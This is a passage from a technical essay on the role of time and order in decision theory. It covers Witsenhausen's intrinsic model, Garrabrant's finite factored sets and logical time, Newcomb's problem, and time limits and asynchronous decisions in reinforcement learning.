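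The justification doesn't need a timeline. The friends share the aim of maximising the sum of P(*w*) · *u*(*w*) over all worlds *w*. If one of them knows that the film is not on Netflix, she can drop the worlds in which it is, because nothing she does now makes a difference there. The remaining sum is her conditional expected utility multiplied by the probability of what she knows, which is a constant and so doesn't change which action is best. Wentworth notes that some problems in decision theory break the assumption that her act has no effect in the dropped worlds. It would fail, for example, if someone in those worlds were simulating her choice.

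His standard is also rather weak. Suppose the film is equally likely to be on Netflix or on Amazon, and each friend has time to check one of them. If each expects the other to pick at random, both services look equally good, so picking at random satisfies the standard. They then find the film with probability 3/4. If they had agreed beforehand who would check which, they would have been certain to find it.

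Statisticians had already developed a similar approach for influence diagrams, which are directed acyclic graphs with nodes for chance events, decisions and utilities. The arrows into a decision come from what the decision-maker will know. Traditional influence diagrams required perfect recall and a path through all the decisions in order. Steffen Lauritzen and Dennis Nilsson dropped both requirements in 2001. In one of their examples, a farmer tests a pig for a disease every month and uses only that month's result to decide whether to treat it, because he keeps no records.

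Their method revises the policy for one decision at a time, choosing the best policy given all the others, until no single revision helps. A revision never lowers expected utility, but the method can stop before reaching the best plan, as it would for the agent who goes left twice when going right twice is worth twice as much. Lauritzen and Nilsson also identified a class of diagrams in which revising the policies in a suitable sequence finds the best plan.

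### Races between processes

Two objections to Wentworth's graphs came up in the discussion of *Against Time in Agent Models*. One was that real processors can behave in ways that fit no sequence of steps. Suppose memory locations X and Y both hold 0. Program 1 writes 1 to X and then reads Y, while program 2 writes 1 to Y and then reads X. Sometimes both programs read 0. In any sequence of these steps, program 1 can read 0 from Y only before program 2 writes there. By then program 1 has already written 1 to X, so program 2 should read 1.

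The reply was that the nodes of the graph should be physical events, since nothing at the lowest level of reality resembles a memory with indivisible reads and writes. This seems right, because a processor often holds a new value in a private buffer before other processors can see it. If we split each write into the moment when a program issues it and the moment when it takes effect, the contradiction disappears. Both programs issue their writes, both read 0, and then both writes take effect. The list of six sequences can't represent this case because it treats every read and write as a single step, but a partial order of smaller events can.

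The other objection is harder to answer. In an ordinary causal model, each node's value depends on the nodes with arrows leading to it, plus noise that is independent of everything else. But what process 2 reads from the database depends on whether process 1 has reached it yet. The critic later added that they had probably misread the post, and that Wentworth does want a model with independent noise but doesn't explain how to build one.

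For the database, we could add nodes for how long each process takes and let the value that process 2 reads depend on them. This works because only process 1 changes the field, so any influence through it goes from process 1 to process 2. But if each process reads a field that the other one writes, and then writes its own, the direction of influence depends on their order. Whichever process finishes before the other starts influences the other. A fixed graph would need arrows in both directions to cover both cases, which would make a cycle. Giving each field a separate node at each tick of a clock would avoid the cycle, but it would bring back the single timeline. *Causal Inference Theory with Information Dependency Models* (2021) compares Judea Pearl's causal graphs, in which the order is fixed, with an older model in which the order depends on who has what information.

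### Information first

The control theorist Hans Witsenhausen introduced this older model, the intrinsic model, in 1971 and returned to it in 1975. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2020) adapt it to games in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form*. They explain that a game tree starts with the order of moves and then adds information, whereas Witsenhausen's model starts with information, from which it may or may not be possible to find an order.

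An agent in this model makes exactly one decision, so a person who decides five times counts as five agents. Let ω be the state of nature, which covers everything left to chance, and let *u*ᵢ be the action of agent *i*. A configuration is a list (ω, *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ). Each agent has an information field, which in finite problems amounts to a division of the configurations into groups, where the agent cannot tell apart configurations in the same group. Agent *i*'s policy *g*ᵢ gives one action for each group. Since the groups can depend on any agent's actions, the set-up does not imply that one agent acts before another.

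Once every agent has a policy, the outcome has to satisfy

*u*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ(ω, *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ) for every agent *i*.

In a tree, we find the outcome by following the branches. In a model that doesn't put all events in a single order, there may be several outcomes or none. Suppose Alice and Bob each choose 0 or 1 and each sees what the other chooses. If both copy what they see, they could both choose 0 or both choose 1. If Alice copies Bob and Bob does the opposite of Alice, no pair of choices fits both policies. A model is solvable if every combination of policies has exactly one outcome in every state of nature.

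A model is causal if we can assign each configuration an order of the agents in which the state of nature and the actions taken so far always determine who acts next and what that agent knows. The order may differ between configurations. Witsenhausen proved that every causal model is solvable. The state of nature determines who acts first and what that agent knows, and the agent's policy then determines its action. The state of nature and this first action determine who acts second and what that agent knows, and so on until everyone has acted.

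Sometimes the order has to vary. Suppose a fair coin decides who learns a secret digit, Ann after heads or Beth after tails. The digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each of them says one digit aloud, and they win if the one who didn't learn the secret says it. They can always win if the one who knows the secret speaks first, because the other can repeat what she says. The model is causal, with Ann before Beth after heads and Beth before Ann after tails. But if Ann always has to speak first, she must guess after tails, and they win only 3/4 of the time. Andersland and Teneketzis, in *Information Structures, Causality, and Nonsequential Stochastic Control I* (1992), show that in some control problems every policy with an order fixed in advance is worse than the best available policy.

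Witsenhausen's model easily represents two people who act at the same moment, since neither has any information about the other. A tree requires an arbitrary choice of which one to put first. If a leader acts and a follower sees it, the information fields alone show that the follower cannot go first. In this model, Ann and Beth's who-was-first game consists of a coin and two agents who have no information, which is consistent with any order. The model leaves out the moments at which the referee asks his questions, and those moments caused the difficulty with clocks.

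Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2021), in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*, show that an important standard theorem carries over to this representation of games. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that, for a player with perfect recall, drawing a complete plan at random before the game is equivalent to randomising separately at each decision. Heymann and colleagues prove this for their games even when players choose from a continuous range of actions. They also prove that the equivalence requires perfect recall.

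Others have since used the representation for applied problems, often restoring some of the order. *Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling* (2025) applies it to leader-follower problems and treats static and dynamic cases alike. *Learning in Games with Progressive Hiding* (2024) uses a simplified version in which turns are numbered and a player's information depends only on chance and earlier moves.

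### Three agents and no first move

Witsenhausen also found a model that is solvable but not causal. It has three agents who each choose 0 or 1, and chance plays no part. Each agent sees a single signal:

agent 1 sees *u*₂(1 − *u*₃)

agent 2 sees *u*₃(1 − *u*₁)

agent 3 sees *u*₁(1 − *u*₂).

Agent 1's signal is 1 if agent 2 chooses 1 and agent 3 chooses 0, and 0 otherwise. No agent can go first, because each signal depends on what the other two do.

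The trouble that Alice and Bob had does not arise here, because at most one agent ever sees a 1. If agent 1's signal is 1, then *u*₂ = 1 and *u*₃ = 0, which makes both of the other signals 0. The same reasoning applies to the other agents.

It follows that agent 1's signal depends only on what agents 2 and 3 would do on seeing 0. This is clear if both of them do see 0. If agent 2 sees 1 instead, then *u*₃ = 1. Agent 3 is responding to a 0, and its choice of 1 makes agent 1's signal 0 whatever agent 2 does. If agent 3 is the one who sees 1, then *u*₂ = 0. Agent 2 is responding to a 0, and again its choice alone makes agent 1's signal 0. In every case,

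agent 1's signal = *g*₂(0) · (1 − *g*₃(0)),

and the other two signals follow the same pattern. Each agent has four possible policies, so there are 64 combinations, and the table gives the outcome of each.

| What agents 1, 2 and 3 do on seeing 0 | Who sees 1 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0, 0 | Nobody | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | Nobody | 1, 1, 1 |
| Either, 1, 0 | Agent 1 | *g*₁(1), 1, 0 |
| 0, either, 1 | Agent 2 | 0, *g*₂(1), 1 |
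| 1, 0, either | Agent 3 | 1, 0, *g*₃(1) |

For example, if all three agents choose the opposite of the signal they see, then all three signals are 0 and everyone chooses 1. Heymann and colleagues list outcomes only for agents who copy or reverse their signals, but the argument also covers agents who ignore them.

A story illustrates the model. Alice, Bob and Carol sit at a round table with their eyes closed, and each holds out either the left hand to the left or the right hand to the right. If two hands meet, the third person hears a clap. Each person has a policy for what to do with and without a clap, and for any three policies, exactly one combination of hands is consistent with all of them. But the game can't start, because nobody can choose a hand until they know whether there was a clap.

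A referee could still work out the result from written policies, like the sealed envelopes in the who-was-first game. He would ask all three people what they do if they hear nothing. If their answers are not all the same, exactly one person should have heard a clap, and he would ask that person what they do if they hear one. Three decisions can therefore take four questions. Asking each person only once isn't always enough, because the referee may choose the wrong question for whoever he asks first.

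This can happen with three agents but not with fewer. If two agents each see anything about the other's choice in the same state of nature, one can have a policy of matching what it sees and the other a policy of doing the opposite, and then no outcome is consistent with both policies.

Physicists reached the same example from a different starting point. In *The space of logically consistent classical processes without causal order*, Baumeler and Wolf (2015) asked what would be possible without global time if ordinary probability theory held for each party and no contradictions arose. They exclude the same two failures as solvability does. In what they call the causal-loop paradox, several outcomes are consistent and nothing determines which one occurs. In the grandfather paradox, no outcome is consistent. With three or more parties, the remaining processes include some that no predefined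 order allows.

Their best-known example, from 2016, is now called the Lugano process. According to *Indefinite Quantum Causality* (2026), it is fully deterministic but can violate causal inequalities, which limit how the parties' results can depend on each other's choices if events have a definite causal order. The formula in *Classical and Quantum Query Complexity of Boolean Functions under Indefinite Causal Order* (2025) is Witsenhausen's with agents 2 and 3 exchanged. That paper uses the process to prove that some computations need fewer queries if they need not follow a definite causal order. The referee's fourth question gives some idea why.

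### What expected utility needs

The expected utility of a combination of policies *g* is

EU(*g*) = the sum of P(ω) · U(ω, the outcome of *g* in ω) over all states of nature ω.

To use this formula, we need to know which policies are possible. The information fields determine this by specifying what each decision may depend on. We also need every combination of policies to have a definite outcome, which solvability guarantees. Order does not appear in the formula. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each toss a coin to decide what to do if they hear nothing. Their three choices differ in six of the eight equally likely cases, so the probability that someone hears a clap is 3/4. A bet on a clap therefore has a well-defined expected value, even though nobody can play the game.

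Banning the combinations of policies that have no outcome, or more than one, might let us assume less than solvability, but one agent's choice of policy would then restrict what the others could choose. We could no longer ask what happens if one agent changes its policy while the rest stay the same.

So far this covers only policies judged in advance. An agent that has received a signal also needs to compare the actions open to it. Heymann and colleagues prove that in a solvable model, an agent cannot change its own signal by changing its policy. If it could, it could respond to each of two signals with the action that leads to the other one, and no outcome would be consistent. So an agent can take its signal as given, hold the others' policies fixed and choose the action with the highest conditional expected utility. This method doesn't work for the absent-minded driver, because his two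 exits count as two agents that must share a policy, and he can't change one agent's policy while holding the other's fixed.

Order still matters for other purposes. People who carry out a policy need a causal model, though the order of events in that model can depend on what happens. Predicting what other players will choose can also require knowing who moves first, as in Penta and Zuazo-Garin's games.

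Some decisions require physical time as well as an order of events. Lamport points out that without physical time, there is no way to tell a failed process from one that is only pausing between events. An agent waiting for a reply may know everything that happened before its latest event and still have no basis for deciding when to stop waiting.

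## Can a decision come before an event that physically precedes it?

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the opaque box a day before the agent chooses, but people who favour taking one box often reason as if the choice came first and the predictor responded to it. In *Saving Time* (2021), Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute takes this as a hint that we need a "logical" time alongside physical time. He thinks of time as the order of causes, so in logical time the decision comes before the filling because the filling depends on it.

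Garrabrant says he doesn't know where logical time comes from or how anyone could learn it. He focuses instead on the loops that logical and physical time produce together. An atom-by-atom simulation of the scene would show the box being filled before the choice is made. But those atoms also make up an agent that, in his view, shouldn't decide as though it could change nothing. The decision therefore comes after the filling in physical time and before it in logical time.

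Ordinary planning involves the same kind of loop. AXRP's podcast episode *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021) gives the example of a chess player whose guess about her opponent's reply influences her move, which influences the reply. We could keep separate time orders, one for physics and one for each agent. Garrabrant thinks this is correct but incomplete, because in some cases the loop is an important part of what happens.

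### Two programs that look for a proof

His example is a prisoner's dilemma between two computer programs that can read each other's code. Each program does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program called FairBot looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

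When two FairBots meet, they cooperate without either having to wait for the other. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. If a formal system can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true", it can also prove *S*. Let *S* be "both FairBots cooperate". If *S* is provable, then each program can find a proof that the other cooperates, so each cooperates and *S* is true. The formal system can carry out this reasoning itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves *S*. If the programs search for long enough, they find the proof and cooperate.

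Alice and Bob each copied the other's choice, so two outcomes were consistent and nothing determined which would occur. The FairBots respond to proofs about each other rather than to each other's actions, and Löb's theorem then rules out mutual defection. Each program's cooperation still seems to cause the other's. Physical order doesn't resolve this, since the two computers could run at the same moment or a year apart. Garrabrant considers giving each program its own order, but he isn't sure which order should go with which program.

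### An abstract version that comes first

Garrabrant hopes to remove the loops by distinguishing a thing from a coarser, more abstract version of it. The chess player's rough model of her opponent's reply comes before her move, and the reply itself comes after. In Newcomb's problem, an abstract model of the action comes before the predictor fills the box, and the detailed physical action comes later. For the FairBots, an abstract proof of cooperation comes before either program actually runs.

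The obvious tool for working this out is Judea Pearl's theory of causal graphs, which includes a method for inferring a graph's arrows from statistics. The method looks for graphs that imply exactly the independences found in the data, using a rule called d-separation to determine which independences a graph implies.

This goes wrong when one variable is a coarse version of another. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) gives a proof, which we can illustrate with three variables: the energies of all the particles in a gas, the gas's temperature (a function of those energies), and the reading on an imperfect thermometer. Once we know the temperature, also knowing the energies doesn't help us predict the reading. The temperature doesn't help either if we already know all the energies, because we can calculate it from them. But under d-separation, if both of these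 independences hold, the reading must be independent of the energies and the temperature together, which is false. So no graph of these three variables implies exactly the right independences.

The arrows also point the wrong way for Garrabrant, who needs the abstract action to come before the detailed one. If we draw an arrow from the energies to the temperature because the energies determine it, the detailed variable comes first. We could instead draw a path from the coarse variable to the detailed one, but then we could add a copy of the coarse variable after the detailed one, and we couldn't use the graph to tell the two copies apart.

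### Histories

*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) replaces graphs with a finite set of possible states and a factorisation of that set. A variable is any way of sorting the states into groups, which are its values, so every question about the state counts as a variable. A factorisation is a set of non-constant variables, called factors, such that every choice of one value for each factor picks out exactly one state. For example, column and row form a factorisation of the 64 squares of a chessboard, but column and colour don't, because a column and a colour together leave four possible squares.

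The history of a variable *X*, written h(*X*), is the smallest set of factors whose values determine *X*. A square's column determines whether it is in the left half of the board, so the history of "left half or right half" is {column}. The colour depends on both column and row, so its history is {column, row}. *X* is before *Y* if h(*X*) is contained in h(*Y*), and strictly before it if h(*Y*) also contains a factor that h(*X*) doesn't. "Left or right" is therefore strictly before colour, while neither column nor row is before the other. Vector clocks work in a similar way, since an event's past contains the past of every event before it.

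In a factored set built from a causal graph, *X* is strictly before *Y* exactly when an arrow or chain of arrows leads from *X* to *Y*. But the definition also covers variables outside the graph, including coarse versions of other variables. If *X* is a coarse version of *Y*, whatever determines *Y* also determines *X*, so *X* can never come strictly after *Y*, as Garrabrant wanted.

However, the order depends on the factorisation. Suppose the state is a pair of bits. Let *X* be the first bit, *Y* the second, and *V* their XOR, which is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ. Any two of these variables form a factorisation, and a fourth factorisation treats the whole pair as one factor. *V* comes after both *X* and *Y* if those are the factors, but if the factors are *X* and *V*, then *Y* comes after both. Larger sets can have far more factorisations. A set of eight states has 1,681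 and a set of twelve has 13,638,241, so we need some evidence about which one to use.

### Inferring the order of two bits

Suppose the two bits have these probabilities:

| *X* | *Y* | *V* = *X* XOR *Y* | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |

The bits differ 10 per cent of the time when *X* is 0 (0.07/0.70) and 10 per cent when *X* is 1 (0.03/0.30), so *X* and *V* are independent. Garrabrant assumes that independent variables share no factors, and shows that *X* must then be strictly before *Y*.

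We can calculate *X* from *Y* and *V*, so every factor in h(*X*) is in h(*Y*) or h(*V*). Since h(*X*) and h(*V*) share no factors, all of h(*X*) is in h(*Y*), and *X* is before *Y*. We can also calculate *V* from *X* and *Y*, so by the same reasoning all of h(*V*) is in h(*Y*). Since *V* varies, h(*V*) contains at least one factor. That factor is in h(*Y*) but not in h(*X*), so *X* is strictly before *Y*. The proof works for any factored set that fits the independence, including those with factors we can't calculate from the two bits.

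A natural reading of the table is that someone sends *X* over a noisy line that flips one bit in ten, and *Y* arrives. The numbers are also consistent with *Y* coming first, but only by coincidence. The line would then have to flip 0s about 4.5 per cent of the time and 1s about 20.6 per cent, and these two rates would have to be exactly right to make *V* independent of *X*.

With only *X* and *Y* as variables, Pearl's method shows that they are dependent but not whether the arrow runs from *X* to *Y* or from *Y* to *X*. If somebody thought of adding *V*, the method would give the right answer, with *X* and *V* as separate causes of *Y*. Garrabrant doesn't rely on anybody to choose the variables. He compares this choice to a doctor's identification of symptoms, which can mislead all the reasoning that follows. But the four pairs of bits already allow 15 variables, counting the constant one,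 and graphs fail when variables determine one another, as many of these do. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Ciarán Lee and Robert Spekkens (2017) with the basic idea of using independences between functions of variables to infer causes, in the special case of two binary variables.

Mayer (2024), in *A Theory of Structural Independence*, gives a version for quantities. If *A* is independent of the sum *A* + *B*, and not by coincidence, then *A* is a cause of *B*, provided each variable in the model has some noise of its own. For example, *A* could be the heat from a wood fire and *B* the heat from a radiator whose thermostat makes up the difference. The total depends on the thermostat's setting and not on the fire, so the radiator must be responding to the fire.

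Garrabrant's original theory covered only finite sets, and he expected its main theorem to fail with infinitely many factors. If we toss infinitely many coins, "all heads" and "all tails" both depend on every coin. They are still independent whatever the coins' biases, because at least one of them always has probability 0. The April 2025 version of Mayer's paper avoids the problem by comparing only distributions that agree on which events have probability 0. Mayer describes the inference about *A* and *B* as a toy example and leaves practical methods of causal discovery for later work.

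### What the independences cannot settle

Garrabrant proved the main theorem in 2021: two variables have disjoint histories if and only if they are independent under every distribution that makes the factors independent. A similar statement holds conditional on another variable. But data come from only one distribution, so we must assume that any independence in it would still hold if the probabilities changed slightly. Pearl's method needs a similar assumption.

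Two fair coins violate it. If *X* and *Y* are fair and independent, *X* is independent of *V*, so the argument above puts *X* strictly before *Y*. But *Y* is independent of *V* too, which puts *Y* strictly before *X*. No factored set fits all these independences, and some of them must be accidents. If the second coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time, *X* and *V* are no longer independent. (Garrabrant and colleagues make the first coin unfair instead, but that leaves *X* and *V* independent.)

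There may also be no useful independences, which Garrabrant notes is likely when many hidden factors produce only a few observable outcomes. Even with a full list of independences, he didn't know whether a computer could always determine if one variable has to come before another. It could check ever larger factored sets for a counterexample, but without a limit on the size it needs to check, failing to find one wouldn't prove that the variable has to come first.

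The fair coins are a serious problem for logical time. Whether two FairBots cooperate is a mathematical fact with only one possible value, so as a variable it is constant and its history is empty. To put such facts in order, we would have to treat them as uncertain and give them probabilities, as a reasoner might before finding a proof. Garrabrant and others had developed a way to do this, called logical induction. But a reasoner with no information about two unrelated sentences may well give each of the four combinations of true and false a probability of about 1/4, as it would for two fair coins. Garrabrant calls this a major obstacle. So factored sets do not yet give an order for the FairBots, although the loop between them was one of those he wanted to remove.

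### Is this order a kind of time?

Critics have questioned whether "before" is the right word. Suppose Bob opens ten envelopes and then tells Alice what was in three of them. Her knowledge depends on three envelopes and his on ten, so hers is strictly before his in Garrabrant's order, although she got it from him. If she had also opened an envelope of her own, neither would be before the other. If she then forgot what was in it, her remaining knowledge would again be before his.

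Garrabrant partly accepted this and said it was one reason he speaks of time rather than causality. In his view, the order concerns the information in Alice's head, and when she forgets something, we are looking at a different variable. This is consistent, but it makes "before" mean something like "depends on fewer basic facts". He also suggested reading the two-bit result as a discovery that *X* and *V* are more basic concepts and *Y* is derived from them.

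Physical time can also differ from this order in a simple machine with two cells, *X* and *Y*. At each step, the machine keeps *X* and replaces *Y* with *X* XOR *Y*. If the cells start out independent with unequal probabilities, they will generally be dependent after one step, and the order correctly puts the original contents of *X* before the new contents of *Y*. But a second step restores the starting state. The cells then have the same histories as at the beginning, so the order can't distinguish the two times.

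Vladimir Nesov raised a more general doubt in the discussion of *Saving Time*. He suggested that we can treat a decision problem as a set of constraints, such as "the prediction matches the choice". Whoever solves it works through the facts in some order, often contrary to their order in physical time, but this order comes from the method of solving. Similarly, the order in which someone fills in a crossword is not part of the finished crossword. For example, the referee who worked out the choices of Alice, Bob and Carol from their written policies had to ask his questions in some order, although there was no order in which the three could have acted.

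In May 2022 Nesov added that he now took logical time more seriously. Perhaps agents should reason in a way that respects it, in a space where later points contain more detailed information about a computation. The order would then matter to the agent even if it isn't part of the world. An agent can let the predictor's response depend on its choice if it works out the choice first, but not if it starts by assuming the box's contents.

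### Does it matter for the choice?

A small factored-set model of Newcomb's problem has three factors: what the agent's decision procedure recommends, whether the predictor makes a mistake, and incidental details such as which hand the agent uses.

| Variable | History |
| --- | --- |
| Abstract action (one box or both) | Recommendation |
| Contents of the opaque box | Recommendation, mistake |
| Everything in the room when the agent acts | Recommendation, mistake, details |

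The abstract action comes strictly before the contents, which come strictly before the full scene, so there is no longer a loop. The detailed action by itself depends on the recommendation and the details but not on the predictor's mistake, so it comes neither before nor after the contents. If the predictor never makes mistakes, the abstract action and the contents have the same history, and neither comes strictly first.

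Garrabrant uses this kind of structure to define when an agent observes an event, in the sense that it can safely assume the event. The agent's action must share no factor with the event, and it must make no difference to anything the agent cares about when the event doesn't happen. In a variant of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, the agent can see the million, but its action and the contents share a factor. By this definition, it hasn't observed the contents and shouldn't take them for granted.

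A causal decision theorist can accept the whole table and still take both boxes. On this view, the recommendation is a common cause of the prediction and the action. It was already settled when the predictor looked, so the agent can't change it now, and calling it an abstract version of the action doesn't make it any less a fact about the past.

The order alone doesn't resolve this objection. Suppose a gene causes both cancer and a liking for smoking, and smoking itself is harmless. The inclination to smoke depends on the gene, the cancer depends on the gene and some bad luck, and the full scene when someone lights a cigarette depends on the gene, the luck and further details. The histories have the same pattern as in the table, with the inclination in place of the abstract action. Yet someone who enjoys smoking has no reason to quit, since quitting would not change the gene.

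A defender of one-boxing therefore has to explain why the agent's recommendation is its own choice and the gene is not. *Notes on Can You Control the Past* offers an answer that requires no influence backwards in time. You can affect only what comes after some place where you exist, but your decision algorithm is much smaller than you are and may have run in other places before you existed. If the predictor ran that algorithm to make its prediction, the decision happened in physical time before the boxes were filled.

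This seems a good answer when the predictor works by simulation, although a causal theorist can still deny that the earlier run was the agent's own choice. It is weaker when the predictor uses a questionnaire, because such a predictor need not run the algorithm at all. The abstract action is then just whatever the questionnaire detected about the agent, and it is much harder to say how that differs from a gene.

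## When does a learning agent need to know the time, and how well do trained agents keep it?

Garrabrant's histories and Lamport's counters order events without measuring the time between them. Most research on learning agents starts from a simpler model, in which the agent and its environment take numbered turns.

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the environment is in some state *s* and the agent chooses an action *a*. The agent then receives a reward *r*(*s*, *a*), which is a number, and the environment moves to a new state *s*′ with probability *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*). One such exchange is an interaction step. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything about the past that helps to predict the future. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to get a high return, which is the sum of its later rewards, with more distant ones counting for less:

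*G*ₜ = *R*ₜ₊₁ + *γR*ₜ₊₂ + *γ*²*R*ₜ₊₃ + …

Here *t* is the number of the step, and *γ*, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1.

The step number labels the rewards but doesn't appear in *p* or *r*. If *p* and *r* never change, the agent faces the same problem in a given state at step 5 as at step 5,000, so it can choose well by looking only at the state. This also depends on the discounting, which gives a reward *k* steps later than another *γ*ᵏ times its weight, however far away both are. With *γ* = 0.9, a reward of 12 that comes two steps after a reward of 10 counts as 12 × 0.81 = 9.72 against that 10, so the agent prefers the 10, whether it is due now or in a hundred steps.

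### Discounting by delay or by date

People don't seem to discount in this way. *Being serious about non-commitment* starts from the observation that people's relative preferences change as time passes, which suggests a discount rate that is lower for more distant rewards. Suppose an agent weights a reward *k* steps away by 1/(1 + *k*), and can have either 10 in five steps or 15 in seven. The 10 is worth 10/6 ≈ 1.67 and the 15 is worth 15/8 ≈ 1.88, so the agent plans to wait for the 15. Five steps later, the 10 is worth 10 and the 15 is worth 15/3 = 5, so the agent takes the 10.

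This agent can compare two rewards without knowing the date, because it measures every delay from the present. But it can't rely on its later selves to carry out a plan. *Being serious about non-commitment* treats the agent's successive selves as players in a game and looks for an equilibrium in which each makes its best choice given what the later ones will do.

Another solution is to attach the weights to dates. For example, a reward at step *t* could have weight 1/(1 + *t*), counted from the start of the agent's life. At step 5 the two rewards still have weights 1/6 and 1/8, so the agent sticks to its plan. But now it has to know how old it is. If someone offers it 10 at once or 15 in two steps, at step 0 it takes the 10, and at step 5 it waits for the 15. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) studies discount functions that change with the agent's age.

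Only exponential discounting avoids both problems. If the weights depend only on delay and preferences never reverse, the weight must fall by the same factor from a delay of *k* to *k* + 1 as from 0 to 1. An agent with any other discount curve will sometimes abandon its plans unless it counts its steps, as the idealised agent AIXI does by definition.

### Deadlines

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now, or wait two steps and get 3 if the deadline hasn't passed by then. If its credence that at least two steps remain is *q*, waiting is worth 3*q*, ignoring discounting, so it should wait only if *q* is more than 1/3.

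Whether an agent needs a clock depends on the kind of deadline. If the process continues after each step with a fixed probability *c*, then *q* is *c*² at every step, so the agent never needs to know the time. It should wait whenever *c* is above about 0.58. A constant risk of stopping has the same effect as discounting, since it multiplies the expected value of a reward *k* steps away by *c*ᵏ. But if the process always ends after step 100, *q* is 1 until the last step and then 0, and only an agent that can recognise the last step can change its choice at that step.

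Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example called the Last Moment problem. An agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and every further step there gives a reward of −1. The process ends after *T* steps, so the agent should jump on the last one. Pardo and colleagues conclude that when *T* is more than 1, an agent that can't observe the time can do no better than stay in A. This is right when *T* is 3 or more, but not when *T* is 2. In that case, an agent that jumps with probability 1/2 at each step nets 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. The absent-minded driver likewise gained by tossing a coin at exits he could not tell apart.

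Their remedy is to include the time left in the state. The environment then amounts to a stack of *T* copies of the original, and each step moves the agent to the next copy. Situations that differ only in the time left become different states, so the process is Markov again. If the time limit never varies, a count of the steps so far would work as well, and the agent could keep that count itself.

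Pardo and colleagues added the time left to what the agent observed in 19 simulated control tasks. The agents learned faster and more reliably on several tasks. A one-legged hopper learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, to gain a little more distance.

Not knowing the time can also spoil learning even when the best policy doesn't depend on it. In another of their tests, an agent has three steps to reach one of two corners of a grid, with rewards of 50 and 20 and a penalty of 1 for each move. Since it always starts with three steps, it can choose well from its position alone: it should set out if a corner is within reach and otherwise stay put. But the agent learned the value of each square partly from the values of its neighbours. Because it didn't know how much time was left, it averaged over visits that ended at once and visits that continued, so the high values near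 the corners spread to squares from which it couldn't reach them in time. It learned to head for the nearest corner every time, even when that corner was out of reach.

Sometimes the deadline is only a convenience for training. Researchers often restart a simulation after a fixed number of steps so that the agent meets more varied situations, even though they want it to keep going indefinitely once trained. Telling the agent how much time is left would then teach it to dive forward just before the deadline. Pardo and colleagues instead have the agent add the estimated value of the state in which the simulation stopped to the rewards it has received, as though the episode had continued. The hopper trained this way on episodes of 200 steps could keep hopping for at least a million steps.

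### A belief about a hidden clock

An agent that can't observe the time left can still have credences about it. In a partially observed Markov decision process, the agent sees only an observation *o* that depends on the state. It keeps a belief *b*, which gives a credence to each state, and updates it after each action:

*b*_new(*s*′) is proportional to P(*o* | *s*′) × the sum of *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *b*(*s*) over all *s*.

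When the clock is hidden, the sum moves every possibility forward by one step, and the first factor reweights the results. Spohn's rule has the same two stages.

Suppose the agent from the first example thinks at the start that it has one, two, three or four steps left, each with credence 1/4. If the offer comes immediately, *q* is 3/4 and the agent should wait. If the offer comes a step later, the process hasn't ended, so the agent has one, two or three steps left and *q* is 2/3. After another step *q* is 1/2, and after one more it is 0, so the agent should take the 1. The agent's only observation, that the process is still going, is the same at every step, so it keeps track of time through its changing belief.

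An agent without such a belief may see the deadline as a random event whose apparent probability depends on what the agent does. As Pardo and colleagues point out, the starting state seems to end the process with probability 1/*T* if the agent stays there for the whole episode, but seems perfectly safe if the agent always leaves immediately. The driver's credence that he was at the first exit likewise depended on his own policy.

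### When the world doesn't wait

In a standard MDP, the environment does not change while the agent decides. In *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption. Their asynchronous MDP adds a default behaviour, such as standing still or repeating the last action, for whenever the agent has no action ready.

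Suppose the environment changes every 50 milliseconds and the agent takes 200 milliseconds to choose an action. If it starts each decision only after finishing the last, it acts at every fourth step, and the default action is used at the three steps in between. Each action also responds to a state that is four steps old. The agent therefore faces a different decision problem from the original, which Riemer and colleagues call a delayed semi-MDP. "Semi" means that several environment steps can pass between decisions.

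They compare the agent with one that acts optimally at every step, and divide the reward it loses into three parts. Some of the loss comes from having to learn, as in any MDP, and its average per step can in principle shrink towards zero, but the loss from inaction doesn't shrink. In one minute our agent makes 300 decisions and leaves 900 steps to the default. In the worst case, the default is always a mistake, and the agent loses some reward on each of those steps however much it has learned.

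More computing power can remove this loss. Four copies of the agent, started 50 milliseconds apart, together supply an action at every step. Riemer and colleagues used this method on simulated Game Boy games, including Pokémon and Tetris, with models orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods allowed.

The remaining loss arises because delay makes every action a response to an old state, and its size depends on how predictable the environment is. Let *p* be the probability of the most likely next state in the least predictable situation. In the worst case, the loss per decision is at least proportional to 1 − *p*ᵈ for a delay of *d* steps. If *p* is 0.95 and *d* is 4, 1 − *p*ᵈ is about 0.19. In a deterministic environment it is 0, since the agent can work out what the state will be when its action takes effect. To do that, the agent has to know how long its own thinking takes.

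Robots raise a further difficulty because their parts run at different speeds. *Retriever* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose cameras produce 30 images a second, while one program chooses movements twice a second and another adjusts the arm 200 times a second. Each part has its own clock and steps, so the robot has no single step number. Zhao and colleagues still place all events on one continuous timeline, which lets them specify exactly which information each part has when it runs. They also require a delay in every feedback loop, which avoids the problem Alice and Bob had when each reacted to the other's choice.

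### Learning to think against the clock

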